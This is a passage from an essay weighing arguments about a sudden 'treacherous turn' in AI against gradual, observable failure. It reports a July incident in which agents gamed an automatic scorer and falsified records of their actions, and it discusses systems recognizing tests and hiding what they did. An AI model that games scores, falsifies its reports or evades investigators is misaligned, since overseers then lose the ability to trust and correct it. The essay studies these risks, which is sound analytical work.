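They also think a system loses little by behaving well before that point, because a weak system that resisted its developers would fail and they would retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods for aligning a superintelligence have to work on the first attempt, because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. On this view, experiments with weaker systems can reveal some problems but can't show that a solution will work on a superintelligence.

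Barnett and colleagues deny that the line between before and after is so clear. They point to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world either. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in a similar position, able to resist control in some situations but not in others. During that time, developers could see failures and correct them. They also object to assuming hidden motives without specific evidence, just as we don't seriously suspect a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone merely because it is possible.

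*Alignment will happen by default* adds that models write out much of their reasoning and are not yet clever enough to hide a plot in it. It argues that if they were inclined to take over, we should already have seen some of them thinking about it, and it questions why they would suddenly start.

The July incident partly supports this argument. The agents misbehaved at an intermediate stage, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, and investigators could read their reasoning within weeks. The agents were trying to get better scores, not to take over the world. But they put great effort into falsifying the records of what they had done. METR found that about 7 percent of the records it examined contained false entries, all on a small scale. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have tried to fool human investigators if they hadn't been concentrating on the automatic scorer.

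The defenders' reason for setting current evidence aside is strongest if the turn is sudden, because developers would then have little time to observe systems between the weak ones they can test and the strong ones they can't. But if culture explains the human jump, it weakens the claim of suddenness more than any other part of the argument. If capabilities rise gradually, developers should learn a good deal about each generation of models from tests on the previous one, and they can go on making repairs like those of Chen and colleagues. They would still have to notice the failures, which becomes harder as AI systems get better at recognizing tests and hiding what they have done.
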